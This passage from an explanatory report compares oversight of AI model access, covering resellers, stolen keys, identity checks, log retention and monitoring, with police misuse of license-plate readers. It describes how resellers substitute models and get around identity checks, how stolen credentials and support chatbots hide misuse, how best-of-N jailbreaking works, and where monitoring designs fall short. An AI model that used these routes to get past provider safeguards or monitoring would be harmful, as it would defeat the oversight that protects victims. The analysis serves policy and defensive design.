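Both figures count servers. The smaller is a snapshot that the researchers analysed in detail, and the larger is the total after further searching. Many of the additional relays may have existed all along, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean the market grew sevenfold. Neither figure gives the number of resellers or customers, since one reseller can run many servers and one server can handle many people. In a cluster of 304 relays hosted in the United States, the researchers saw connections from more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong, about 13 per relay, though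 a whole office may share one address.

The seventeen relays that sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API uploaded about 58 times as much data as they downloaded, which would fit large-scale automated querying. But the researchers couldn't read the requests, and programming agents can produce a similar imbalance because they often send long files and resend the whole conversation with each new question.

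Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) surveyed 100 of these services and found that 40 per cent took cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, which are pegged to a currency such as the dollar. Payments from wallets that Chainalysis suspects are Chinese rose above normal in the days after American companies released new models. This suggests that customers want the newest model quickly, but Chainalysis says its data can't confirm the cause. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) also described rapid growth in the market by October.

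### Why resold access is so cheap

Resellers can charge less than the provider because they often pay little or nothing for the accounts. In *Inside the underground market for AI access*, Kirk (2026), who works for the login security company Okta, describes how resellers collect promotional credits meant for new customers. The largest credits go to startups, up to $100,000 from Anthropic and $350,000 from Google. In *Who Are the Token Brokers?*, Lenhard (2026) found brokers who buy startups' unused credits and resell them.

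Resellers also use flat-rate subscriptions, because a subscription that one person uses for an hour a day can be worth much more to a reseller who keeps it in use around the clock. Customers also share subscriptions without a reseller. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) reports that Chinese AI companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them across teams of developers.

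Published prices differ widely. The lowest are in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, for which Lenhard (2026) tracked 49 relays and compared their prices with the official price.

| Who gave the figure | What it covers | Share of the official price |
|---|---|---|
| Lenhard, June 2026 | The ten cheapest of 49 relays | 2–6% |
| Qian, in Pixel Magazine, August 2026 | Access to Claude in China | About 10% |
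| Lenhard, August 2026 | An offer that a startup founder received | 50–60% |
| Kirk, September 2026 | The steepest discounts on subscriptions | 10–30% |
| One seller, quoted by ITPro | Its own charges for Claude models | 5–15% |

Lenhard misstates the value of one package, which cost 425 yuan and bought $3,333 worth of Anthropic credit. He describes this as $0.13 of usage for every dollar spent, but 0.13 is the price in yuan of one dollar's worth of usage. At about seven yuan to the dollar, the package cost roughly $60, so each dollar bought more than $50 of usage. The discount was about 98 per cent, which fits the rest of his data.

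### Paying for one model and getting another

These prices are for the model named in the advertisement. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at CISPA, a German centre for information security, tested whether customers get that model. They found 17 resellers whose services appeared in the code of 187 research papers, picked three popular ones and tested eight models at each between September and December 2025.

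To identify each model, researchers sent it a fixed set of questions and compared its answers with those of known models. Of the 24 resold models, 11 matched a different model from the one advertised. Three more matched the advertised model, but their answers were unusually far from its normal ones.

At two of the resellers, for example, the model sold as GPT-5 answered like GLM-4-9B, a small model that anyone can download. Six of the 11 mismatches pointed to a weaker model, but four pointed to a stronger or newer one, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. Those resellers may have had spare capacity on the better model, or the test may have confused closely related models.

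When the researchers tried the test on models whose identity they knew, it wrongly rejected 3 per cent of genuine cases. If all 24 resold models had been genuine, it should have rejected about one, so such errors alone are very unlikely to explain the 11 it did reject. The result covers only three sellers, tested a year ago, and no Claude models.

Passing the test didn't guarantee good service either. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched at all three resellers, yet it answered only about 37 per cent of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84 per cent through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers limited how long the model could reason to save money. Higher prices didn't predict better results.

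Substitution matters for oversight because the intended provider never receives the request. If a customer asks for GPT-5 and the request goes to a different model, OpenAI can't log it or apply its safeguards. If the customer later shows an investigator a harmful answer they believe came from GPT-5, OpenAI may truthfully report that it has no record of it.

### Stolen keys

A thief with a stolen key doesn't need an account of his own. Kirk reports that in April 2026 a software architect received a $25,000 bill for AI use he hadn't authorised, and that another organisation's bill reached nearly $1 million before anyone stopped the fraud. A victim who notices the charges can cancel the key. Until then, the thief's activity appears in the log under the name of a paying customer with a good record, which may look less suspicious than a new account would.

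Okta examined one collection of stolen data that criminals had posted in August 2026. It came from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and contained dozens of working API keys and thousands of valid session tokens, the small files that keep someone logged in to a website. A thief with a token doesn't have to log in, so a strong password and a second proof of identity don't help. Some of these tokens belonged to services other than AI companies, and a single collection can't show how common the theft is.

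In the best-known legal case, Microsoft sued members of a group it calls Storm-2139 in December 2024 for using its customers' stolen credentials to get into its Azure OpenAI service. According to the company, some members built tools for misusing the service, others sold access to them, and the buyers made forbidden images, including fake intimate pictures of celebrities. Microsoft won a court order to seize a website the group relied on, and in February 2025 it named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft said members began blaming one another after the seizure, which suggests that the lawsuit disrupted the group but does not show how much misuse it prevented.

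Stolen and resold access also hides attackers. According to CyberScoop, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that attacks using AI agents had risen markedly since September, and that some attackers relied on illicitly resold access to models. If such an attacker bought access through a relay, a provider that traced the attack to an account would still have to identify the attacker, and the reseller might know only the buyer's cryptocurrency wallet.

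### Searches as a favour

Police officers share access too, often without payment. One deputy in Hall County, Georgia, resigned after running ten unauthorised Flock searches for a co-worker who didn't have access, according to the Institute for Justice. Another resigned after asking a co-worker to run searches on people she knew.

When an officer runs a search as a favour for a colleague, the log correctly names the officer who typed it, which makes the misuse harder to recognise. A reviewer who suspects stalking will look for a connection between that officer and the driver, and there may be none. The officer may not know why the colleague wanted the search. If the colleague spread ten searches over several officers, each officer's record would show only a few, which would hardly stand out.

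In early 2025, a federal drug agent used the password of a police officer in Palos Heights, Illinois, to search Flock's license plate reader system for someone suspected of an immigration violation, 404 Media reported. Illinois law forbids using license plate readers for immigration enforcement. The searches appeared under the officer's name, but he reportedly didn't know about them. His department later changed the password.

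Flock now requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from the officer's phone, so a borrowed password alone is not enough to log in. But an officer who wants to help can still read out the code. And no login check prevents an authorised user from searching on someone else's behalf, as in the Hall County case.

Reducing the number of logins may make it more common for people to run searches as favours for others. Under the cuts Hall County's sheriff planned, about 100 employees would have to ask someone else to run any search they needed. Some of those requests will be legitimate. The department could require the officer who runs a search to enter the name of whoever asked for it. That kind of detail exposed the improper searches in San Francisco. An officer doing a dishonest favour could leave the name out, but he would then have to explain the search as his own.

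### Documents and selfies

Anthropic began requiring identity checks from some customers in April 2026. ITPro reports that Anthropic uses the identity company Persona to verify some new accounts, and asks for a government-issued ID and a live selfie. This should make it much harder for one person to open hundreds of accounts under invented names.

An identity check doesn't stop someone from recruiting real people to pass it. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes a trade that includes brokers who create false credentials and people who provide biometric data, such as a face scan. The trade exploits some of these people. A student who shows her own passport and face will pass an honestly run check, whatever she then does with the account.

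But a check can succeed without being impossible to beat, if it costs the reseller more than the account is worth. A reseller makes a profit on an account when

*p* × *v* > *c*,

where *p* is the share of the official price it charges, *v* is the official value of the usage it gets before the provider closes the account, and *c* is what the account costs to obtain. At 10 per cent of the official price, a $100 credit brings in $10. If recruiting someone to pass the check costs $20, the reseller loses money. A $100,000 startup credit brings in $10,000, enough to pay for 500 such recruits. Providers should therefore check most carefully the people who receive the largest credits.

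Checks also leave gaps when only one company in the chain requires them. The seller that charges 5 to 15 per cent gets its $100 credits from Amazon for Bedrock accounts, which Anthropic's check on its own new accounts doesn't cover. Resellers who find Anthropic too strict have a reason to move to whichever cloud platform requires the least identification. A check at sign-up also can't prevent someone from stealing a verified account later.

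Anthropic doesn't appear to have published any measure of the checks' effect. Qian still found access to Claude on sale at about a tenth of the official price while the company was tightening its controls, so the checks evidently haven't closed the market. They may have made it smaller or more expensive. If accounts became scarce, prices should rise, and tracking prices at the same relays from month to month would show whether they did. The prices in the table can't show this because they cover different products.

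The check may take an honest customer only a few minutes, but it means giving another company a copy of an identity document and an image of their face. If that image leaks, the customer can't change their face the way they could change a password. Some people have no accepted document, and others, such as journalists working under a hostile government, have good reasons to stay anonymous. Limiting the check to some accounts spares most customers, but the provider then has to choose whom to ask.

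The three American agencies also recommend watching how accounts behave, including looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and subscriptions with far more use than one person would need. These signs can expose a shared account whose owner passed every identity check. They will also flag a legitimate new customer working to a deadline, who could then explain the activity or verify their identity.

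The NSA, CISA and the FBI also suggest subtly changing the answers sent to suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful for training models. This is riskier for honest customers than a ban, which they would know about and could appeal. They may use the altered answers in a product or in research without learning that the provider suspected them.

### Making a stolen credential less useful

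Other remedies limit what a thief can do with a credential. A passkey replaces the password with a secret on the user's phone or computer, so there is no password to steal or read out to a colleague. Kirk writes that Okta hasn't yet seen passkeys used in any of the sign-up fraud it tracks. That is encouraging, but fraudsters have little reason to use passkeys while so many services accept an email address. Okta also sells login products, so it has an interest in recommending passkeys.

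A passkey doesn't protect someone after a thief copies their session token, because the thief can skip the login. To stop that, the service has to tie the session to the device by regularly checking that the device holds a secret the thief couldn't copy. API keys can work similarly if the operator's hardware signs each request with a secret stored on it, so that a stolen copy of the key would be useless on another machine. These checks inconvenience honest users, who have to register a new device whenever they lose a phone or replace a laptop. A company that moves its software between rented servers has to register each new server.

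Restricting a key to known internet addresses is simpler and has much the same effect. A key that works only from an app company's own servers is little use to a thief elsewhere. The restriction suits a company with fixed servers better than a freelance programmer who works from home, trains and hotels.

Short-lived credentials shorten the time a thief can use them. One attacker whom Anthropic investigated used a stolen key for about three weeks. If that key had expired after an hour, a thief who stole it at a random moment could have used it for half an hour on average. But malware that stays on the victim's computer can steal the next credential too, and the operator still needs a longer-lived credential to request the short-lived ones. The operator also has to write and maintain the software that renews them, which is easy for a bank but a burden for someone running an app alone.

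A spending cap limits the damage, though it doesn't keep the thief out. With a cap of $500 a month, the architect would have lost at most $500 instead of $25,000. The provider would also have had a reason to contact him when his spending, normally far lower, suddenly hit the limit. But the cap applies to a surge of new customers as well as to theft, so an app can stop working on the day it becomes popular. A warning at half the limit would give the owner time to raise the cap.

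Caps also help when nobody has stolen a key. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, notes that some resellers send their customers' requests through companies' unprotected support chatbots. Tying the company's key to a device or an address doesn't prevent this, because the key never leaves the company's server. The chatbot would be far less useful to resellers if the company limited how much each visitor could ask and made the chatbot refuse requests unrelated to its products. These restrictions would hardly affect honest visitors with ordinary questions.

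There seem to be no published trials of how much any of these measures reduces theft or resale. A provider could run one by giving a random half of its new business customers a default cap that they can change, then comparing losses from stolen keys between the two groups. It could test address limits and short-lived keys the same way.

### Legal action against resellers

The remedies above try to make an account harder to misuse, but resellers have kept finding new accounts. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, which Feldman (2026) wrote with Ibrahim Dagher and Kevin Xiao for the legal publication Lawfare, argues that the American government should go after the resellers themselves and already has the tools to do so. It describes them as a distribution network that advertises openly on GitHub, Telegram and the Chinese shopping site Taobao.

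A House committee advanced a bill in April 2026 that would add to those tools by creating a public list of those responsible for extracting American models' capabilities and authorising sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Such a law would be easier to use against a large AI company with foreign investors and bank accounts than against a reseller in a rented office.

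Resellers can be hard to identify. Fifteen of the 17 that Zhang and colleagues studied were run by individuals without transparent identities, and only one had a valid company registration in China. American courts have little power over someone in Beijing who takes payment through Alipay, but they have more power over businesses that resellers depend on, such as American hosting companies and stablecoin issuers, which can often freeze the coins. However, Team Cymru found relays on 457 networks, with no hosting provider responsible for more than about 11 per cent, so closing the relays at any one company would leave most of them running.

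Legal action could also hurt lawful businesses. Some companies openly route requests to several providers' models, and developers use these services to compare models or to keep working when one provider is down. Zhang and colleagues separate these companies from illicit resellers by asking whether the seller documents where requests go, whose credentials it uses and which legal entity is behind it. A law based on those questions would catch fewer honest companies than one that covered every intermediary, but a cautious bank or hosting company might still drop every intermediary.

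If a lawsuit shut down a reseller, its customers would also lose access, including researchers who used it because they had no official way to use the model. Counting the resellers that closed after a lawsuit would exaggerate its effect unless the count allowed for how often resellers close anyway. Four of the 17 resellers in the CISPA study had stopped operating by the time the paper was finished.

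## Who keeps the logs, for how long, and who must look?

Finding the person behind a resold account or borrowed login takes time, and an investigator can use only records that still exist. How long those records last depends on the provider's terms, what the operator has negotiated and sometimes the law.

### What AI providers keep

Ansari compared the documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon as of May 2026 and found that all four can trace a request to a customer's account. He then assessed this kind of tracing against twelve types of adversary, which combine three levels of capability with four roles, such as developer or end user. He rated it adequate against two types, partly adequate against two, inadequate against two and not applicable to the other six.

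Tracing also fails once the provider has deleted the request. The table shows how long each provider keeps ordinary text requests by default. The 90-day figure comes from Ansari, and the rest come from OpenAI's data controls page, Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Google's *Abuse monitoring* and the Google Cloud terms.

| Service | What it keeps by default | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Prompts, answers and classifier results | Up to 30 days |
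| Anthropic's API, Fable and Mythos models | Prompts and answers | 30 days |
| Anthropic's API, other models | Prompts and answers | Up to 30 days, or not at all |
| Google's Gemini API | Prompts, added context and answers | 55 days |
| Google Cloud, Google's own models | Prompts, for some customers | 90 days |
| Google Cloud, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Prompts and answers | Up to 30 days |

Anthropic describes the default retention for its other models in two ways. *How long do you store my organization's data?* commits the company to deleting API requests and answers within 30 days. Its developer documentation says the company does not store them by default. An operator that makes promises about retention to its own customers should get the retention terms written into its contract.

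Some features only work if the provider keeps data for longer. OpenAI stores saved conversations until the customer deletes them, and Anthropic keeps the results of large batch jobs for 29 days. Both companies let operators with zero data retention use some of these features, but still store the data from them.

Customers need OpenAI's approval for zero data retention and must meet extra requirements. OpenAI also offers a milder version, which keeps customers' text out of the abuse logs but lets other features store it. Anthropic's sales team arranges zero retention separately for each organisation. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* lists several areas in which a customer has to act to get zero retention. Under a 2025 version of its rules, Google Cloud logged prompts only for customers without an invoiced billing account, and those customers could apply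 for an exemption.

These arrangements suit a bank with a legal department better than someone running an app alone. They also shift some oversight to customers, since OpenAI makes those with either arrangement responsible for making sure their users follow its policies.

### Monitoring under zero data retention

Under zero data retention, a classifier can still check each request as it passes through, and block it. The provider mainly loses the ability to go back and compare requests.

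A provider may still keep some data under zero retention. Anthropic keeps its safety classifiers' results, and if its software flags a conversation, it may keep the text for up to two years. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material so that a person can review them.

OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from one customer's use of a model if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent what it calls severe risk activity. After giving the customer written notice, it may keep whatever its classifiers flag and have staff read it. The notice is fair to an honest business, but a company that had set up an app as cover would learn of the investigation before OpenAI had kept anything.

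Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has gone further with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, requiring 30 days' retention on every platform that offers them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says this is because some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through.

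If each variation of a request had a 1 per cent chance of success, 300 variations would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A filter that checks each request without keeping a record of it cannot detect that the same person has already asked 299 times.

The rule is less clear for customers who use a cloud platform. According to Anthropic, data from customers who use Google Cloud stays in Google's environment. But Google Cloud's terms require customers who want Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to agree to share the data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Both statements could be accurate, for instance if Anthropic's software checks the data inside Google's systems, but a law firm would want to know whose staff could read its clients' papers.

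### Deleting data and deleting evidence

A license-plate network keeps plate sightings, which show where drivers have been, and a log of officers' searches. It can delete one without the other. Flock's new seven-day default applies only to the sightings, so a department could delete the record of a woman's movements after a week and still prove years later that an officer had searched for her 400 times.

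A Utah State Tax Commission policy, which cites the state code, requires the commission's investigators to keep a record of how many searches they make, with the type of crime and the incident numbers, for at least five years.

Deleting the sightings can leave an investigator unable to learn what the officer found out, because the log may not record it. But an auditor checking whether a search was proper mainly needs the case file, which is kept.

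An agency can extend the seven-day default to as long as a year if an elected official or governing body approves, The Inquirer reported. Flock's figure of 90 per cent of searches within a week covers only searches without a full plate, according to Langley. It leaves out searches for a known plate, which are the kind that a detective tracing a suspect or a stalker would run.

In an AI model's logs, the sensitive data and the evidence of misuse are usually the same text. Deleting logs protects a patient who asked about her illness, but it also protects an attacker who asked for ransomware. The provider can apply different rules to the two requests only if it has already told them apart.

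The retention period therefore matters most for misuse that no classifier noticed. Suppose a hospital discovers a break-in six weeks after the attacker used a model to write the malware. OpenAI or Anthropic would normally have deleted the requests by then unless software had flagged them. Google would keep requests to its Gemini API for another 13 days.

Long campaigns cause a similar problem. The Alibaba campaign that Anthropic described ran for about three months, so a log that keeps requests for 30 days would have held only about a third of it at any one time.

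A provider could delete the text but keep the account, the time and the classifier's score. It would then know that an account had set off the malware classifier 40 times, but it couldn't check whether those flags were false positives. An operator accused on that basis would need its own logs to clear itself, so an operator that protects its customers by not keeping logs also gives up its best defence.

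### What central logs cost, and ways to keep less

A provider that keeps everyone's requests holds business plans, medical questions and unreleased code in one place. Thieves may steal these logs, a court may order the provider to hand them over, and the provider's own employees could snoop through them, as some police officers do with police databases.

Anthropic tries to limit this last risk. By default, none of its staff can read the conversations it retains for Fable and Mythos. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in defined circumstances, such as when a conversation has been flagged, and every access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter. Eligible customers can also get a record of these accesses, so someone outside the company has a reason to read the record.

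Keeping only flagged requests would greatly reduce what the provider holds. A provider that receives ten million requests a day and keeps them all for 30 days would hold 300 million at any time. If it kept only the 0.2 per cent that a classifier flags, it would add 20,000 a day and hold 14.6 million even after two years, about 5 per cent as many.

But the provider would lose evidence of misuse in which each request looks harmless, such as distillation or a harmful job split into small pieces. Keeping a random sample as well would help detect large campaigns, but it would do little to catch someone who sends ten requests.

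Both leading American companies have recently turned to a different remedy, in which the customer stores the data and the provider's software examines it there. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing in August. Software compares a customer's related requests. When it finds a risk, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI's staff learn only the risk's category and severity. OpenAI can act on that information, and a customer who appeals can choose to share the underlying text.

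Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system, in which customers can keep the data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse and stolen credentials. It sends flags to the customer's own security team, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. Anthropic has since added this arrangement to its developer documentation, beside what it now calls legacy zero data retention.

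Sending flags to the customer suits a bank, which can check them itself and would want to know about a stolen key, but it works very badly when the customer is misusing the system, because the warning goes to the misuser. OpenAI's version is safer in that case because OpenAI also receives a signal. Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify what its staff would learn if a customer ignored a serious flag.

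Neither design fully solves misuse spread over several operators. If each operator's requests stay in its own store, the software can link requests only within that store. A provider could compare the signals from two customers, but a category and a severity wouldn't reveal that both customers' requests targeted the same hospital.

### Names in shared logs

Police also disagree about how much a log should reveal. Van Pelt reported on Have I Been Flocked that Flock had removed officers' names and license plates from network audit logs, which cover searches by other agencies. According to van Pelt, Flock cited "officer safety" as the reason.

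Some secrecy may be justified, because a published log could identify an undercover officer or, if it includes plates, warn a suspect that detectives are looking for his car. These risks are greatest when an agency releases its logs to the public. They are a weaker reason to withhold the details from another police department.

Van Pelt objects that without names and plates, outside agencies and stalking victims can't spot suspicious searches. His site depends on those details, so he has a stake in this, but the Braselton case supports him. The police chief there had run 2,707 searches for only 42 plates, and 411 of them were for the same one. With both columns blank, those entries would look like 2,707 unrelated searches that anyone in the department could have run, and Bakely could not have looked up her own plate.

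Much of the benefit would remain if Flock replaced each officer and each plate with a code that stayed the same across entries. Another agency could still count 411 searches by one user for one car, then ask the officer's department for an explanation without knowing the officer's name. Van Pelt's own pages already show targets by code, and the pattern is still easy to see.

Flock would have to generate the codes with a secret key, because a plate of seven letters and digits has at most 36⁷ possibilities, or about 78 billion. A computer that tried a billion a second against an ordinary scrambling formula could test them all in under 80 seconds. With a secret key, a driver who feared a stalker would have to ask whoever held the key to look up her plate, and that should be someone other than the police department she suspects.

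### Do agencies use optional safeguards?

Audit Assistance was free for agencies, but by early August only about one in four had turned it on, a company spokesman told the Post, as The Inquirer reported. About a week later, after the Post published its investigation, Flock said about a third of its 7,000 agencies had turned it on. That would be an increase of nearly 600 agencies, though both fractions are rounded.

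Low uptake limits how much misuse even a good detector can catch. If a tool catches 80 per cent of misusers at the agencies that run it, but only a quarter of agencies do, it catches 20 per cent of misusers overall. The true share would probably be lower, since a chief who misuses the system has little reason to turn the detector on.

The obstacle was probably that an administrator had to spend time on the flags, didn't know about the setting, or preferred not to find anything. It can't have been the price. Langley told the Post that Flock hadn't made its safeguards compulsory sooner because he hoped local and state lawmakers would do so, and he said they haven't.

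The compulsory rules Flock announced in August cover both Audit Assistance and case codes. Rankin and Lauer gave the deadline as January 1. If an officer skips the code in an emergency, the system will flag the search for review.

The announced measures are at different stages. Two-factor authentication became mandatory at the beginning of August. The November 11 version of Langley's post still gave the end of the year as the deadline for the audit tool and the case codes, so an agency could still have neither in early December. Langley's post presents automatic lockouts as a decision, but according to The Inquirer, Flock was only considering them when it made the announcement.

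EFF's *Too Little, Too Late* (2026) asks what would stop Flock from reversing these rules. Little besides its contracts and the publicity would. The Institute for Justice (2026), drawing on its lawsuit against Norfolk, also objected that an audit achieves nothing when the team assigned to it is understaffed. Although Flock can force an agency to receive flags, it can't make anyone there investigate them properly.

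In Utah, the choice is largely left to the agencies. In November KSL published a survey of more than 30 law enforcement agencies there, 23 of which answered. Many reported limiting access, requiring a reason or an active case number, and carrying out regular audits, but the details varied widely. Some kept plate sightings for seven days and others for up to nine months. West Jordan's police said they audited their system every week.

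The agencies that didn't answer may well have weaker safeguards, since a department with weekly audits has good reason to mention them. The survey also relied on what agencies told a broadcaster, which may differ from what their auditors do.

KSL's reporting also uncovered what appears to be the first publicly known case of misuse in Utah. In November 2025, a detective in Tooele County searched for the car of a woman's estranged husband while he was dating her, and viewed 20 sightings of it. He had entered the number of a closed case. Flock's required case codes would stop a search like this only if the software also checked whether the case was open.

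### What the law requires of police

Thirteen states require police departments to audit their officers' use of license-plate readers, according to a count by New York University's Policing Project reported in The Inquirer. The other 37 leave the decision to local officials or the agencies themselves. These laws make the department responsible for the audits, which helps little when its chief is the one misusing the readers. Langley told the Post he hoped mayors and city managers would press for regular audits or supervision by outside police.

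Huntsman (2026), in *Draft Legislation For Use Of License Plate Readers*, reported that Utah lawmakers were drafting a bill to tighten the state's rules by requiring audits four times a year. Agencies would also have to publish their policies and investigate employees suspected of misuse. An officer who began stalking someone on a random day would have about six and a half weeks, on average, before the next quarterly audit, compared with three or four days in a department that audits weekly.

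At least eight states make misuse of licence-plate readers a crime. Georgia classes it as a misdemeanour "of a high and aggravated nature." Prosecutors elsewhere can sometimes use general laws on computers or stalking. An officer in Orange City, Florida, who had used plate data to follow his girlfriend pleaded no contest to unauthorised use of computers. He received five years' probation and a $618 fine.

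Idaho bars using plate data for personal purposes but does not make misuse a separate offence. East Idaho News' *Jerome County sheriff used Flock cameras to search for wife's vehicle* quotes the ban from the state code. The attorney general, Raúl Labrador, brought no charges against the sheriff. He told the Post that his office had no authority to prosecute and that he was working with legislators to close the gap.

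The sheriff's successor asked what would deter the next officer if this one faced no consequences. Even with a criminal law, a prosecutor would have had to disprove the sheriff's claim that he was testing the system. Taking away someone's right to work as a police officer may require less proof. Utah's police standards council suspended the Tooele detective's certification for 18 months.

### What the law requires of AI companies

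Laws on advanced AI mostly concern the company that develops the model. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Ansari points out that this threshold takes no account of what happens when people use the finished model. The Act does require developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks and to report serious incidents.

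The Act puts duties on operators mainly when they use AI for purposes it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. These operators must keep the system's automatic logs that they control for at least six months. The European Commission proposed in 2025 to delay these rules. Where the rules apply, an operator whose provider deletes requests after 30 days would need to keep its own log. The rules normally wouldn't cover an app that helps tenants write letters.

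California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, require large developers of the most powerful models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. The reporting deadline is normally 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

Neither law requires developers or the companies that build apps to verify their customers' identities or keep their requests for a set period. In California, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A fraud run through a dating app would cause far less harm than that.

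One provision of SB 53 could matter for logs because it requires a large developer to comply with the safety framework it publishes, and to publish and justify any material change. If a company's framework committed it to keeping logs for 30 days, it would have to do so or publicly justify the change. Nothing similar binds Flock to its August announcement.

### What providers gain and lose by looking

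Anthropic predicted in a risk report that its 30-day retention rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention," according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, hospitals and law firms did object, and that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the models.

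On August 19, OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero data retention for its frontier models, and said that some recent models had come with retention requirements. About two weeks later, Anthropic announced a customer-controlled system. Until it is ready, Anthropic is letting eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention for their internal business applications.

Less than three months after Anthropic had called retention necessary to detect serious attacks, it exempted some of its largest customers. The exemption covers a bank's own staff but not a public app where anyone can sign up, and the exempt customers are probably among the less likely to attack anyone. But their keys are attractive to thieves, and Anthropic gave stolen credentials as a reason for keeping data.

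Competition produced a worse result in the short term and perhaps a better one later. Customers refused to hand over their data, so two companies designed ways to monitor it without holding it. If the new systems work, more requests will be monitored than under the old form of zero retention. Nobody outside the companies has yet shown that they work, and a provider under pressure to keep large customers has reason to set its alarms to go off rarely.

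Rankin and Lauer reported, from a tracker kept by the campaign group DeFlock, that more than 50 agencies or local governments cancelled, suspended or rejected a Flock contract, or turned off their cameras, between January and mid-August 2026. That is under 1 per cent of the 7,000 agencies Flock counts. The company still changed its rules about a week after a national newspaper described officers stalking women, so the fear of losing many more customers may have influenced it more than the losses so far.

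Torin Monahan, who studies surveillance at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, told the Post that Flock didn't want "any impediments to police adoption." Flock has accepted the August rules, which are a mild impediment. A warrant requirement would be a much larger one, and a spokesman said the company was neither able to mandate it nor responsible for doing so.

AI companies can also earn money from customers they forbid. In *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026), the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti put Anthropic's revenue from buyers of grey-market access to Claude at up to $2.3 billion. That upper figure might cover only sales through resellers, or everyone who used Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it, including travellers and employees of foreign companies. A company can only estimate where such users are, since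 they hide their location.

Even a much smaller sum would give a provider some reason not to look too closely. When it bans a reseller's paid account, it loses that income, and if the reseller opens another, the income returns along with the misuse. But some bans can help the provider financially. Accounts that run on free credits bring in nothing and use up computing power, a flat-rate subscription in constant use may cost more than it earns, and a distiller who copies the model may take away future customers. A provider therefore has more to gain from banning resellers who pay little than from banning those who pay full price, whatever the resellers' customers are doing.
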